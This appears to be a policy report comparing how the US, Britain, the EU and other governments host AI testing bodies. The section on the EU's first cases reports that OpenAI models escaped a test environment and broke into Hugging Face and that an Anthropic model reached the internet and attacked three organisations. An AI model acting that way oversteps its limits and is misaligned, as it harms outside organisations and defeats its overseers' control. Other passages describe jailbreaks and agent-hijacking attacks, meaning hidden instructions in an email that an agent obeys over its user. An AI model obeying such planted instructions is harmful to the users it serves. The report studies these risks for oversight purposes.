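The first model tested was an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The American testers tried publicly known jailbreaks, most of which got past the model's built-in safeguards. The second was OpenAI's o1, which solved 45% of a set of 40 public hacking challenges. The best comparison model solved 35%, a difference of only four challenges. The testers had access to both models before release but published their reports two to four weeks after the models went on sale.

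In January 2025 the institute published experiments on agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material such as an email, and an AI agent that reads it obeys them instead of its user. The strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time against the agent they tested. The researchers then designed new attacks for that agent, and the best one worked 81% of the time.

A fixed security test can therefore make a model look much safer than it is. The testers responded by building a system that generates attacks, keeps the most effective ones and varies them to find stronger ones. According to NIST, they also built an imitation of Google's office software and filled it with thousands of realistic files to make the test environment believable.

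### A new name and purpose in June 2025

Trump revoked Biden's order on the day he returned to office in January 2025. The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February. No law required the institute to exist, but the new administration kept it.

In June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He said, "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards," although the institute had never had the power to limit anyone. He also told the centre to oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. This task, which belongs to trade negotiators, gave the testers a role in promoting the industry whose products they examined.

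Lutnick also made the centre the industry's main government contact for testing. The administration's AI Action Plan, published that July, gave it 17 tasks, according to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, a recruiting page from December 2025. The tasks included security research, voluntary standards and tracking competition with other countries. A year later the centre had about 30 employees.

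Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that people had expected the centre to shift from safety to speeding up AI. It still kept testing models for skills useful in hacking and in making chemical and biological weapons. Its publications changed the most. Its first major report under the new name, in September 2025, compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones.

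DeepSeek did poorly in the tests. Its most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents using the DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as those using American models to follow a hijacker's instructions. The comparison was somewhat unequal, because the testers ran DeepSeek's downloadable weights themselves, while most of the American models came with their companies' own protections. But anyone who downloads the weights also gets them without such protections, so the finding was useful to businesses considering them. Lutnick concluded more broadly that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted".

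### Two directors and a deleted web page

Collin Burns, who had done research at OpenAI and Anthropic, became the centre's director in April 2026 and lasted four days. The Washington Post reported that he had been asked to resign, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI*. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says that the White House intervened to remove him, partly out of hostility to Anthropic, which was then in a legal fight with the Pentagon. But the Commerce Department said that Burns was still completing his paperwork when it chose someone else, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). In both accounts, the government chose him and changed its mind within days, and neither mentions any fault in his work.

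His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. On 5 May Fall announced the testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The centre had also renegotiated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, so it had access to models from five leading American developers. The announcement disappeared from NIST's website within days.

Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026) cites a source who said staff had to take the page down without being told why. Gold's later CNN article, *‘It feels like early COVID’*, reports that the White House said the announcement would conflict with the executive order Trump was planning. The White House also told the centre to stop communicating with the public and to stay out of meetings with other agencies. The last instruction is odd because the centre's job included coordinating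 the other agencies' work on AI risks.

Officials fought over whether civilian or intelligence agencies should evaluate AI models. *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway*, a Washington Post story by Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku, quotes one person calling the dispute a "knife fight." Trump's June order gave the NSA the main role in the new classified tests.

Fall resigned on 20 July, after three months. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that his appointment had always been temporary, though in April the department had called him simply the centre's "next Director". NIST's director, Arvind Raman, had been in his job for three weeks when he also became acting head of the centre. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but had not done so by early November.

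### What did the centre stop publishing?

On 9 June the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told the centre to pause its public reports on AI models while the government carried out Trump's order. According to Gizmodo's summary of the story, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, officials were increasingly worried that people could use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The centre was to keep testing and share its results inside the government.

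In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the centre had "stopped publishing its research". This claim is too broad, and the table shows what happened to each kind of publication.

| Kind of publication | Before the June 2026 halt | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Assessments of particular American models | Two joint reports with Britain in late 2024 | None |
| Assessments of Chinese models | Several, including DeepSeek | Continued, with GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 |
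| Tests of Chinese models for propaganda and censorship | In the 2025 DeepSeek report | Reportedly dropped |
| Guidance on how to test | Regular drafts | Continued, with drafts on handling incidents during tests and on measuring uplift |

American models still appear in the reports on Chinese ones for comparison, as they did in the one on Kimi K3.

NIST's running list shows no report devoted to an American model's abilities between the joint tests of 2024 and the halt, although the centre did publicise the flaws it found in ChatGPT Agent. So such reports had already stopped appearing when the halt made this official, just as the models were becoming much better at hacking.

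The centre's partners could still publish. In October 2026 the company Scale AI released DualChem, which it had developed with the centre. DualChem has 600 questions about chemistry work that could lead to a useful material or a harmful one. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), Scale ran about 30 frontier models on the questions. The best model got about 67% right, and models usually answered even when they identified a possible harmful use. The government chose the subject, so this is partly the centre's work, but a company announced the results.

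The missing results on Chinese propaganda are harder to explain, because an agency that only wanted to promote American AI would surely have published them. The AI Action Plan told the centre to test Chinese models for Communist Party talking points and, "as appropriate", to publish the results. In August Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, wrote to Lutnick about reports that the latest assessments had left them out.

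Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, also objected to the halt. In a letter to the White House, included in his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), he argued that open findings help other researchers and that the centre's report on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe products. He accepted that the NSA should have a role but asked that the centre be allowed to publish where possible.

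The security argument has some merit, because criminals could use a detailed report to choose a model and get past its safeguards. But Britain's AISI had published findings on Mythos in April without revealing its methods. The American centre could likewise have published its findings and left out the dangerous details.

### The decisions on Mythos and Fable

In June 2026 Anthropic released Fable, a public version of Mythos with extra safeguards. The Commerce Department soon used its export-control powers to force the company to withdraw both models, because officials feared that users could get around the safeguards. At about the same time, the White House asked OpenAI to give its newest model, GPT-5.6, only to government-approved partners.

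Government testing is supposed to inform decisions like these. The centre seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before it went offline, and Fall received a briefing on what the model could do. But Transformer describes the centre's role as peripheral and says its evaluations apparently had little influence on the outcome.

The people with influence were mostly political figures, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks. After the first discussions, Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials. Bessent and Wiles then pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic to restore access. According to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026), Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, and Bessent thought Cairncross was moving too slowly.

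Anthropic said the restrictions were overblown and had no basis in technical facts. The government eventually let both companies release their models widely. It never published the test results, so outsiders can't tell whether it overreacted in June or relented too easily afterwards.

Belonging to the department that issued the ban did not give the centre a say in it. A different part of Commerce, the Bureau of Industry and Security, handles export controls, and its head took part in the early discussions. The episode may also have made companies more wary of giving the centre unreleased models, because they now know that another office in the same department can take those models off the market.

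### Why the budget is sometimes $10 million and sometimes $15 million

Congress set aside up to $10 million for the institute in March 2024, and the centre's annual allocation was still $10 million in 2026. Some reports give a figure of about $15 million because they include $5 million a year from a loan. The centre is borrowing $10 million over two years from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for improvements to federal computer systems.

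The difference affects comparisons with Britain's AISI. The Associated Press used the smaller figure and put AISI's budget at eight times the centre's. Transformer used the larger one and put it at almost six times.

The smaller figure better reflects what the centre can count on, because agencies normally have to repay the fund, though the terms vary. If the centre had to repay the full $10 million over five years out of an unchanged budget, it would lose $2 million a year, a fifth of its regular money. Even $15 million is only $500,000 for each of its 30 or so employees, and that must cover computing, offices and outside experts as well as salaries.

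### Closer to the White House

In October 2026, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that three senior officials from the centre, by then renamed CAISSI, would answer to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office. A White House official said that problems coordinating with Commerce had shown the need for the change.

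A senior Commerce official added that six months earlier Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre. If so, Commerce had agreed to share control around the time Burns was removed, and the White House did not simply seize the centre from an unwilling department.

The informal reporting that the Associated Press described in November was a looser arrangement. Critics feared political interference, and Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists said she hoped such powerful institutions would have nonpartisan or bipartisan experts.

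The Mythos decisions showed how little the centre could achieve from a distance, which supports those who expected it to gain prominence. But within three months the same White House had removed a director, deleted an announcement and stopped reports. An informal arrangement also makes it hard to establish later who asked for a finding to be changed or withheld. A written arrangement would at least give Congress a document to examine.

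### How much of this was the host's fault?

The centre's troubles have four main sources, which contributed roughly as follows. Congress is also responsible for the small budget, whichever agency receives it.

| Trouble | NIST | Commerce's trade mission | Lack of a statute | Presidential politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small budget | Some | Little | Some | Little |
| Loss of directors | Little | Little | Some | Main cause |
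| Halt to reports | Little | Little | Some | Main cause |
| Small part in the Mythos and Fable decisions | Some | Little | Some | Main cause |
| Focus on the weaknesses of Chinese models | Little | Main cause | Little | Some |

NIST deserves the least blame. Its building investigations have taken years, but the centre and its British partner assessed Kimi K3 within a week of the model's release. NIST's main drawback is its low rank. The centre's head reports to NIST's director, who reports to the commerce secretary, so a warning has to pass through both before it reaches the cabinet. The centre also receives less than 1% of NIST's budget of more than $1 billion.

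Commerce's trade mission probably influenced what the centre chose to study, since reports on the weaknesses of Chinese models help to promote American ones. A more innocent explanation is that the Chinese models' weights were downloadable, so the centre could test them without signing a confidentiality agreement. But confidentiality can't explain why the centre published so little on American models after their release, when anyone could test them.

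The lack of a statute made every other problem worse. No law required the centre to publish, obliged the White House to consult it, or reserved its budget. A statute, which some members of Congress have proposed, could do all three. But it would do less to protect the centre's leaders and staff. CISA, for example, had a statute and still lost its first director and, later, much of its staff.

Most of the damage in 2026 came from the White House, and moving the centre to another department would not have prevented it. Trump also dismissed the director of the NSA and a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which was supposed to be independent. A department with a more influential secretary might have won more of the arguments in June. But Bessent's influence seems to have come from his standing with the president, so the testers would lose that protection whenever the secretary changed.

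Despite this, the centre did some things well. Transformer reports that the centre's technical staff are widely regarded as among the strongest in Washington. Companies kept sharing their models after a change of president, a new name and new terms, and OpenAI publicly asked the government to strengthen the centre. This support is limited evidence of the centre's quality, because companies can easily support a tester that can't block their releases.

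NIST's May 2026 count of more than 40 evaluations by the centre covers tests before and after release as well as other research. It doesn't show how many were thorough or led a developer to fix something. The companies' own safety reports on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses found by Britain's AISI and none found by the American centre, according to Transformer. The centre may have reported others privately, but its reputation depends mostly on work that outsiders can't see.

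The staff are also the easiest part of the centre to lose. By August CNN was describing Christiano as a former adviser to the centre. When the FBI's cyber warning unit moved to Homeland Security in 2003, at most half of its staff went with it. A similar loss would leave the AI centre with about 15 people, most of whom could earn far more at the companies whose models they test.

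## Where have other governments put AI testing?

Britain and the European Union, like the United States, put their AI testers in departments that promote the technology industry. Britain gave its testers plenty of money and freedom to hire, but no legal powers. The EU gave its testers strong legal powers and has struggled to hire enough people to use them.

### Britain's institute

In 2023 Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, set up a £100 million taskforce on advanced AI. Its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, reported to Sunak and to the technology secretary. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November, and a Labour government renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. AISI describes itself as a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

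DSIT is also responsible for helping the AI industry grow. Its 2025–26 annual report describes AISI's tests of more than 30 advanced models alongside a Sovereign AI Unit, backed by up to £500 million, and AI Growth Zones, where the government wants companies to build data centres. On the day it renamed AISI, the government also announced a partnership with Anthropic, whose models AISI tests, to find uses for AI in public services. *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), a minister's written answer to Parliament, links the institute's national security work to ensuring that AI "delivers on its potential for UK growth".

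AISI has about £66 million a year. In August 2025 it had around 250 staff, about 90 of them technical, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. It can pay technical specialists more than ordinary civil servants, and has advertised salaries of up to about £145,000 for them. It can hire people of almost any nationality for many technical jobs. Hogarth told Transformer that the government had deliberately freed AISI from much of the usual bureaucracy. Early recruits included Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI.

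Leung is now both AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser, so a worrying finding can reach the prime minister without passing through several layers of DSIT. AISI also has close links with the security services. Transformer reports that in September 2025 AISI appointed an interim director who had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. It also works with GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre. These links help AISI obtain secret information and be heard within government, but some depend on individuals who could leave.

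AISI publishes more than its American counterpart. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that safeguards were improving, but that testers could still get around them in every system they examined, according to CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance*. In one comparison, testers took 10 minutes to find a general way past a model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for another model released six months later.

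AISI has also studied the limits of its own methods. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports on a briefing about how much computing power testers let a model use. Tests that allow too little may miss hacking skills that appear only when a model can work on a problem for longer. A tester with a small budget could therefore falsely reassure a government.

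Developers have publicly credited AISI with finding flaws. In September 2025 OpenAI said the institute had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses, and the companies' 2026 safety reports list others. But Anthropic credited the British and American testers together when it described similar work in 2025. Counting only the flaws credited to one of them may therefore understate the American centre's contribution.

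No law requires companies to cooperate with Britain's AISI. In April 2024, Politico reported that most leading developers had not given AISI access to models before release, five months after promising to work with governments on testing. Access later improved, but the White House's request that OpenAI and Anthropic withhold new models from AISI showed how easily it could end.

### How much of Britain's lead is due to its host?

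Size is a better explanation than the duty to promote AI for why Britain's institute, AISI, has achieved more than America's, because DSIT and the US Commerce Department both have that duty. AISI has 250 employees, roughly eight times as many as the American centre's 30 or so, so its staff can specialise in hacking, biology or safeguards, and test several models at once. The two spend about the same per person. AISI's £66 million is about $89 million at the exchange rate Transformer used, or roughly $356,000 per employee, while the American centre's regular budget of $10 million comes to about $333,000 per employee.

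DSIT did help AISI in some ways. It was only months older than the taskforce, so it had few established habits to defend, and it let AISI hire on unusual terms. It also funds Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol to which the government had promised AISI priority access. A department that promotes AI has good reason to buy such a machine even if it does no testing. Promoting AI and testing it help each other here, and moving the testers elsewhere could lose that benefit.

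Political support probably mattered more. Sunak wanted Britain to lead on AI safety, and his Labour successors kept the institute and its funding. AISI has also changed leaders and had an interim director, but ministers have not stopped it from publishing about leading models. British ministers also have less to lose than American ones when a tester finds a flaw in an American product. DSIT would face a harder test if AISI found a serious danger in a model from a company that the Sovereign AI Unit was supporting.

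Money and political support therefore explain most of Britain's lead, and freedom in hiring explains much of the rest. A different department could have offered the same terms if the prime minister had insisted. DSIT itself contributed flexibility and access to its computing power, which were useful but not unique.

### The EU AI Office and its powers

The European Commission, the EU's executive, created the AI Office in January 2024. The founding decision (European Commission, 2024) put the office in DG CNECT, the directorate-general for communications networks, content and technology, and made it follow DG CNECT's annual plan. CAIDP Europe's *EU AI Office* describes the office as a slight adaptation of the directorate for AI and digital industry. The Commission thus gave the new enforcement work to some of its existing industrial policy staff.

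The office's structure still reflects both jobs. According to the European Commission's *European AI Office*, its six units include one for regulation and compliance, one for AI safety, one for innovation, and one for excellence in AI and robotics. The office also helps companies adopt AI and tries to make Europe more competitive.

The AI Act sets duties for providers of general-purpose models, with stricter ones for models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model does so if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties, through the AI Office. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, sets out powers that become steadily more intrusive:

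1. The office can demand documents, such as a company's own test results.
2. If those are inadequate, or an independent scientific panel warns of a systemic risk, the office can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so. The company must provide access, which can include source code.
3. The office can require the company to correct a breach or reduce a risk. In the most serious cases, it can restrict sales of the model, withdraw it or recall it.
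4. The Commission can fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, the maximum would exceed €9 billion.

Before ordering changes, the office may negotiate with the company. If the company promises to deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make that promise binding and close the matter. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, published by the European Commission, says that officials will normally try informal technical talks before using any formal power.

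These powers far exceed AISI's, but the Act does not require developers to get the office's approval before release. The office can demand a model that a company would rather not share, while AISI often tests models earlier because companies voluntarily give it access.

### Too few people for the job

When AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos model in April 2026, the EU's AI Office could not yet compel Anthropic to hand it over. Anthropic later offered access to the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. A member of the European Parliament asked whether the Commission had enough technical skill to enforce its rules. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, replied that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*).

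When the powers took effect, the safety and compliance units together had 71 staff, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. The Commission expected to add about 40 posts in 2027. Filling them all would bring the total to about 111, little more than half the 200 that Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, had called for.

The Commission's personnel rules are part of the problem. In 2025 the office advertised salaries of roughly $55,000 to $120,000, taxed at low rates, while experienced technical staff at leading AI companies could earn more than $1 million. It could hire only EU citizens, and some applicants took other jobs while they waited. Applications for lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, but the Commission did not announce that it had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, until the summer of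 2026. At least two of the office's staff moved to AISI in 2025. An independent EU agency would probably have similar trouble hiring, because EU agencies generally use the same pay and staff rules.

The office can get some help from its scientific panel of 60 independent experts and from outside contractors. In 2025 it offered about €9 million in contracts for work on testing and risk assessment. But it still needs its own specialists to judge that work. In July 2026 it was recruiting people who can both run model evaluations and investigate possible breaches of the law (EU Careers, 2026). Few people can do both, and AI companies also want to hire them.

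### The first cases

OpenAI and Anthropic were the first companies to face the new powers. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. An Anthropic model also got onto the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. Both companies volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them inadequate and sent each company a formal request for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. Virkkunen made the requests public in October.

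In early December, Bloomberg News reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which it might open that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only asked for information and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

The main legal difficulty is that the AI Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during tests. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers have disputed whether the Act reaches that far. If it does not, the office has the least power over models still inside the laboratory, where a pre-deployment tester most needs access.

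The office was therefore fairly quick to use its power to demand information, doing so within months of gaining that power. It has not yet shown that it can evaluate a frontier model against a developer's wishes or force a company to fix a problem. Either might take years, judging by a case under the Digital Services Act, the EU law that covers online platforms. The Commission opened proceedings against the social network X in December 2023 and fined it €120 million two years later.

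### Can the Commission police an industry it promotes?

Critics worry as much about the Commission's dealings with other governments as about its support for AI companies. In *Closing the EU Enforcement Gap*, Kai Zenner and Maria Koomen (2026) point out that the Commission writes digital laws, enforces them and judges how well they work, while also negotiating over trade. Zenner works for Voss, so the criticism comes partly from within EU politics. They describe how the Commission delayed decisions against Apple and Meta in 2025 after American tariff threats. Those decisions came under the Digital Markets Act, which limits the power of the largest platforms, but the same pressure could affect cases against American AI companies.

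The proposed Digital Enforcement Agency would have 450 to 500 people, most of them from the Commission. The Commission would still decide which companies the rules cover, but the agency would investigate and impose fines. Its leaders would have fixed terms, and fees on companies would provide some of its money.

Bruegel's *The case for a European Union digital enforcement authority* (2026) uses a simple game to explain why such a separation might help. Suppose, with invented numbers, that enforcing a rule is worth 2 to the EU and costs the United States 1, while a trade war would cost the EU 5 and the United States 3. If Washington is certain to retaliate, the Commission gets 2 − 5 = −3 by enforcing the rule and 0 by giving way, so it gives way. If an independent agency has to enforce the rule, Washington loses 1 by accepting the decision and 4 by retaliating, so it no longer gains anything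 by threatening to retaliate.

This argument depends on politicians being unable to control the agency. European governments could still change the law or cut the agency's funding, and Washington might retaliate anyway to discourage other countries.

Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, does not yet recommend moving AI enforcement out of the European Commission to a separate agency. In its view, AI and the law on it are changing so fast that the Commission needs enforcement experts nearby when it revises the rules. It recommends an agency for the Digital Services Act, where the rules are more settled and political pressure is strongest. The AI Act requires the Commission to review by August 2029 whether AI enforcement needs an agency.

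The Commission denies that politics affects its decisions. In 2025 two of its directors wrote that its digital rules were "not linked to trade negotiations" (European Commission's *Response to concern over US influence on DMA enforcement* (2025)). Officials also argue that the people who write the rules and those who enforce them share knowledge more easily when they work in one institution. Zenner and Koomen reply that the AI Office has struggled to coordinate even with the Commission's other digital enforcement teams, for example on deepfakes.

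The Commission defended combining regulation with promotion more directly during a dispute over an adviser. In 2026 it chose Jim Hagemann Snabe, chairman of the German company Siemens, to advise it on spreading AI through industry. Forty-one members of the European Parliament asked how the Commission would prevent undue influence, according to Euronews' *Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick draws conflict of interest questions* (2026). A Commission spokesperson told Euronews that regulation "always goes with innovation" and that Snabe's role was on "the other side". This describes the AI Office's mandate fairly, but it doesn't explain what officials should do when regulation and innovation conflict.

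As of March 2026, Bruegel had found no evidence that the Commission had enforced its digital laws wrongly, though it noted that outsiders can rarely tell when officials have chosen not to open a case. The cases against OpenAI and Anthropic will be a better test of its enforcement, because both companies are American and the Commission could easily use the research exemption as a reason to drop them.

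### Hosts in other countries

Most other governments with AI institutes have also put them in a ministry for industry, science or technology, or in a research body that such a ministry funds. The figures in the table are approximate, and several date from 2025 or earlier.

| Country | Host | Legal power | Approximate size | Main output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Information-technology Promotion Agency, under the economy ministry | None over developers | 30 staff, with plans to expand | Guides to evaluating and attacking models; testing software |
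| South Korea | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, funded by the science ministry | The science ministry, not the institute, enforces the 2026 AI law | 30 staff | Tests of Korean models; research on methods |
| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University | None | S$50 million for the whole centre | Tests in several languages; research on safeguards |
| Canada | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | None | C$50 million over five years | Research grants; work with the National Research Council |
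| India | IndiaAI Mission, under the electronics and IT ministry | None | A network of universities and other partners | Research on deepfakes, bias and testing tools |
| Australia | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | None | A$30 million at the start | Advice to government and regulators; opened in 2026 |
| China | Cyberspace Administration for compulsory checks; a separate association of research bodies | The administration can keep a chatbot from the public | No reliable total | Hundreds of registered AI services; research on frontier risks |

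None of these countries put its institute in a new independent agency. Governments may have chosen existing bodies more for speed than because they had carefully compared the options, since ministers could set up an institute there without waiting for a major new law. South Korea and Singapore put their testers in research institutions rather than in a ministry, which may help them recruit scientists, but the government still controls much of their funding.

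China is the main exception on legal power. Since 2023, companies offering chatbots to the Chinese public have had to complete a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration. A 2024 technical standard calls for them to prepare at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, including challenges to "core socialist values". A government can therefore require checks before release on a large scale. But China's checks mainly concern chatbots' answers to the public and reveal much less about whether a model could help someone attack a power grid.

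### What the international network has in common

Britain, the EU, the United States and seven other governments work together in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science. The other seven include Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Canada and Australia, but not India or China. The American centre founded the network in November 2024, according to NIST.

The members began by testing the same models together. In 2024 American, British and Singaporean testers examined a version of Meta's Llama 3.1, partly to learn how small differences in method changed the results. A later exercise, led by Singapore and Japan, covered ten languages. The testers found that safeguards were often somewhat weaker in other languages than in English, so a country that tested models only in English could easily miss these weaknesses. They also found that people still had to check the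 work of AI graders.

Shared software has also made common methods easier to use. In 2024, AISI released its evaluation software, Inspect, for anyone to use, and the American centre built its agent-hijacking experiments on it. Testers in different countries can run the same task and look for the reason when their results differ.

In February 2026 the network published the practices its members agreed on for automated evaluations, along with a list of open questions. These are the easiest tests to share because software can repeat them exactly. It is harder to agree on tests in which experts spend weeks attacking a model, or on work that relies on secret knowledge of weapons.

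The network's members have very different hosts and legal powers, so governments can agree on methods without choosing the same kind of institution. But each member still needs developers and its own government to give it access to models and permission to publish.

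## How do other US departments compare as hosts?

The United States already divides AI testing among several departments. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, assigned the new classified tests to three agencies outside the Commerce Department.

| Job | Who does it | Whom they must consult |
|---|---|---|
| Design the tests of hacking ability and set the threshold for a "covered frontier model" | Treasury, NSA and CISA | The National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and NIST |
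| Decide whether a model is covered | The NSA's director | The National Cyber Director, the science adviser, CISA and other Pentagon officials |
| Design the arrangement for early access | Treasury, NSA and CISA | The National Cyber Director, the science adviser and NIST |

NIST therefore has a say in how the tests work, but no formal say in the verdict on a particular model. It gained even this role late, when the White House added the commerce secretary to the consultations after a draft in May, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. Axios' *AI+ Government* reports that the order does not mention NIST's AI testing centre.

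Under the order, the government can have access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer gives it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run vital services. Many summaries wrongly describe this period as up to 30 days before public release. If those partners had the model for three weeks before the public did, the government could have it for up to 51 days before the launch. The May draft allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14. Trump refused to sign that draft hours before the planned ceremony because he feared slowing American companies down, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026).

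Developers can't refuse the label, even though they can decline to give access. Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a think tank, wrote in a post quoted by Breaking Defense that the NSA decides by a test "you can't see or contest". Under the order, officials share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate".

The White House showed companies a fuller framework in August. Axios reports that it covers only closed models, which developers keep on their own servers, and does not clearly define what counts as a national security risk. Developers would have to keep detailed logs of who used a model during the review. Officials encouraged companies to submit versions as close to release as possible, which makes the results more relevant but leaves less time to fix problems. Leaving out open models is harder to defend. Nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded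 it, so testing before release matters even more.

### One tester or several?

No single agency knows enough about hacking, nuclear weapons and disease, which is a good reason to use several testers. They can also catch one another's mistakes. Suppose each of two teams has a 60% chance of finding a particular flaw. If they work independently, the chance that both miss it is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%, compared with 40% for one team. The benefit shrinks if they use the same questions and methods, and disappears if they always miss the same flaws.

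Extra testers also take up more of a developer's time. If three agencies each want a model for two weeks and take turns, they need six weeks. They can work simultaneously only if the developer can support three teams at once, probably in the busy weeks before a launch. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) advises companies that already have agreements with Commerce to work out how the classified tests fit with those agreements. Every additional group with access is also another possible source of leaks.

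Responsibility is already unclear. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order does not specify what resources and roles agencies should have in developing the tests. The August framework assigns model review to various officials instead of one office. In September, companies still did not know how to approach the government or who would see their models, according to Axios. A similar division of duties confused British officials during the horsemeat scandal.

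Agencies have also had uneven access to AI models. In April 2026, the NSA and Commerce's testers could use Anthropic's Mythos but CISA could not, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026). Two months later, Trump told CISA to help design tests for such models.

President Biden had tried a simpler arrangement, which would have kept the specialists while giving companies one office to deal with. His national security memorandum of October 2024 made the AI Safety Institute the main contact for developers who volunteered their models. The NSA was to run classified tests of hacking ability, and the Energy Department was to test for nuclear and radiological dangers.

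Some legislators, such as Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, still want both the intelligence agencies and Commerce to have a role. Himes said it would be "insane" for intelligence agencies not to have early access to models with hacking skills (Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026)).

### The Energy Department

The Energy Department has the widest scientific expertise of the candidates. Its 17 national laboratories include Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, which design nuclear weapons and employ biologists and chemists. Contractors run all but one of the laboratories as federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), so they can set pay more freely than the civil service can.

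The laboratories also have some of the world's fastest supercomputers, but these help less than they might because leading AI companies usually keep their models on their own servers. One exception is Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, where OpenAI installed one of its models in 2025. When testers run a model on their own machine, the developer cannot log their questions or change the model during testing.

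The department also controls secrets that most other testers cannot see. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about the design of nuclear weapons is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out. A tester without the right clearance therefore cannot check whether a model's answer about nuclear weapon design is correct.

The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after nuclear weapons for the Department of Energy, helped Anthropic without revealing weapons secrets. Its experts gave the company a list of signs that separate a worrying conversation about nuclear technology from a harmless one, such as a student's question about reactors, and Anthropic used the list to build a filter. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that, in a test on a few hundred artificial questions, the filter caught about 95% of the worrying ones and flagged none of the harmless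 ones. Real users are less predictable, but this is a good example of a government tester's knowledge improving a safeguard.

The weapons laboratories are also used to reporting bad news. Los Alamos and Livermore review each other's warheads. Every year the laboratory directors must report in writing whether the weapons are safe and reliable. By law, the energy and defense secretaries must pass these reports to the president unchanged, and the president then forwards them to Congress. No AI tester in the United States has a comparable right to have its findings reach the president and Congress.

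However, the Department of Energy has large AI ambitions of its own. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, under which the department is combining its supercomputers and data to build AI for science. The aim is to double the productivity of American research within a decade. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were among the two dozen organisations that agreed to take part. The department has also offered land at four of its sites for AI data centres.

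The Department of Energy's history is a reason to worry about having it both use and test a company's models. The department got many of its laboratories from the Atomic Energy Commission, where Milton Shaw moved money from reactor safety to the breeder reactor. An energy secretary whose main scientific project relied on a company's models would have a similar reason to neglect tests of those models.

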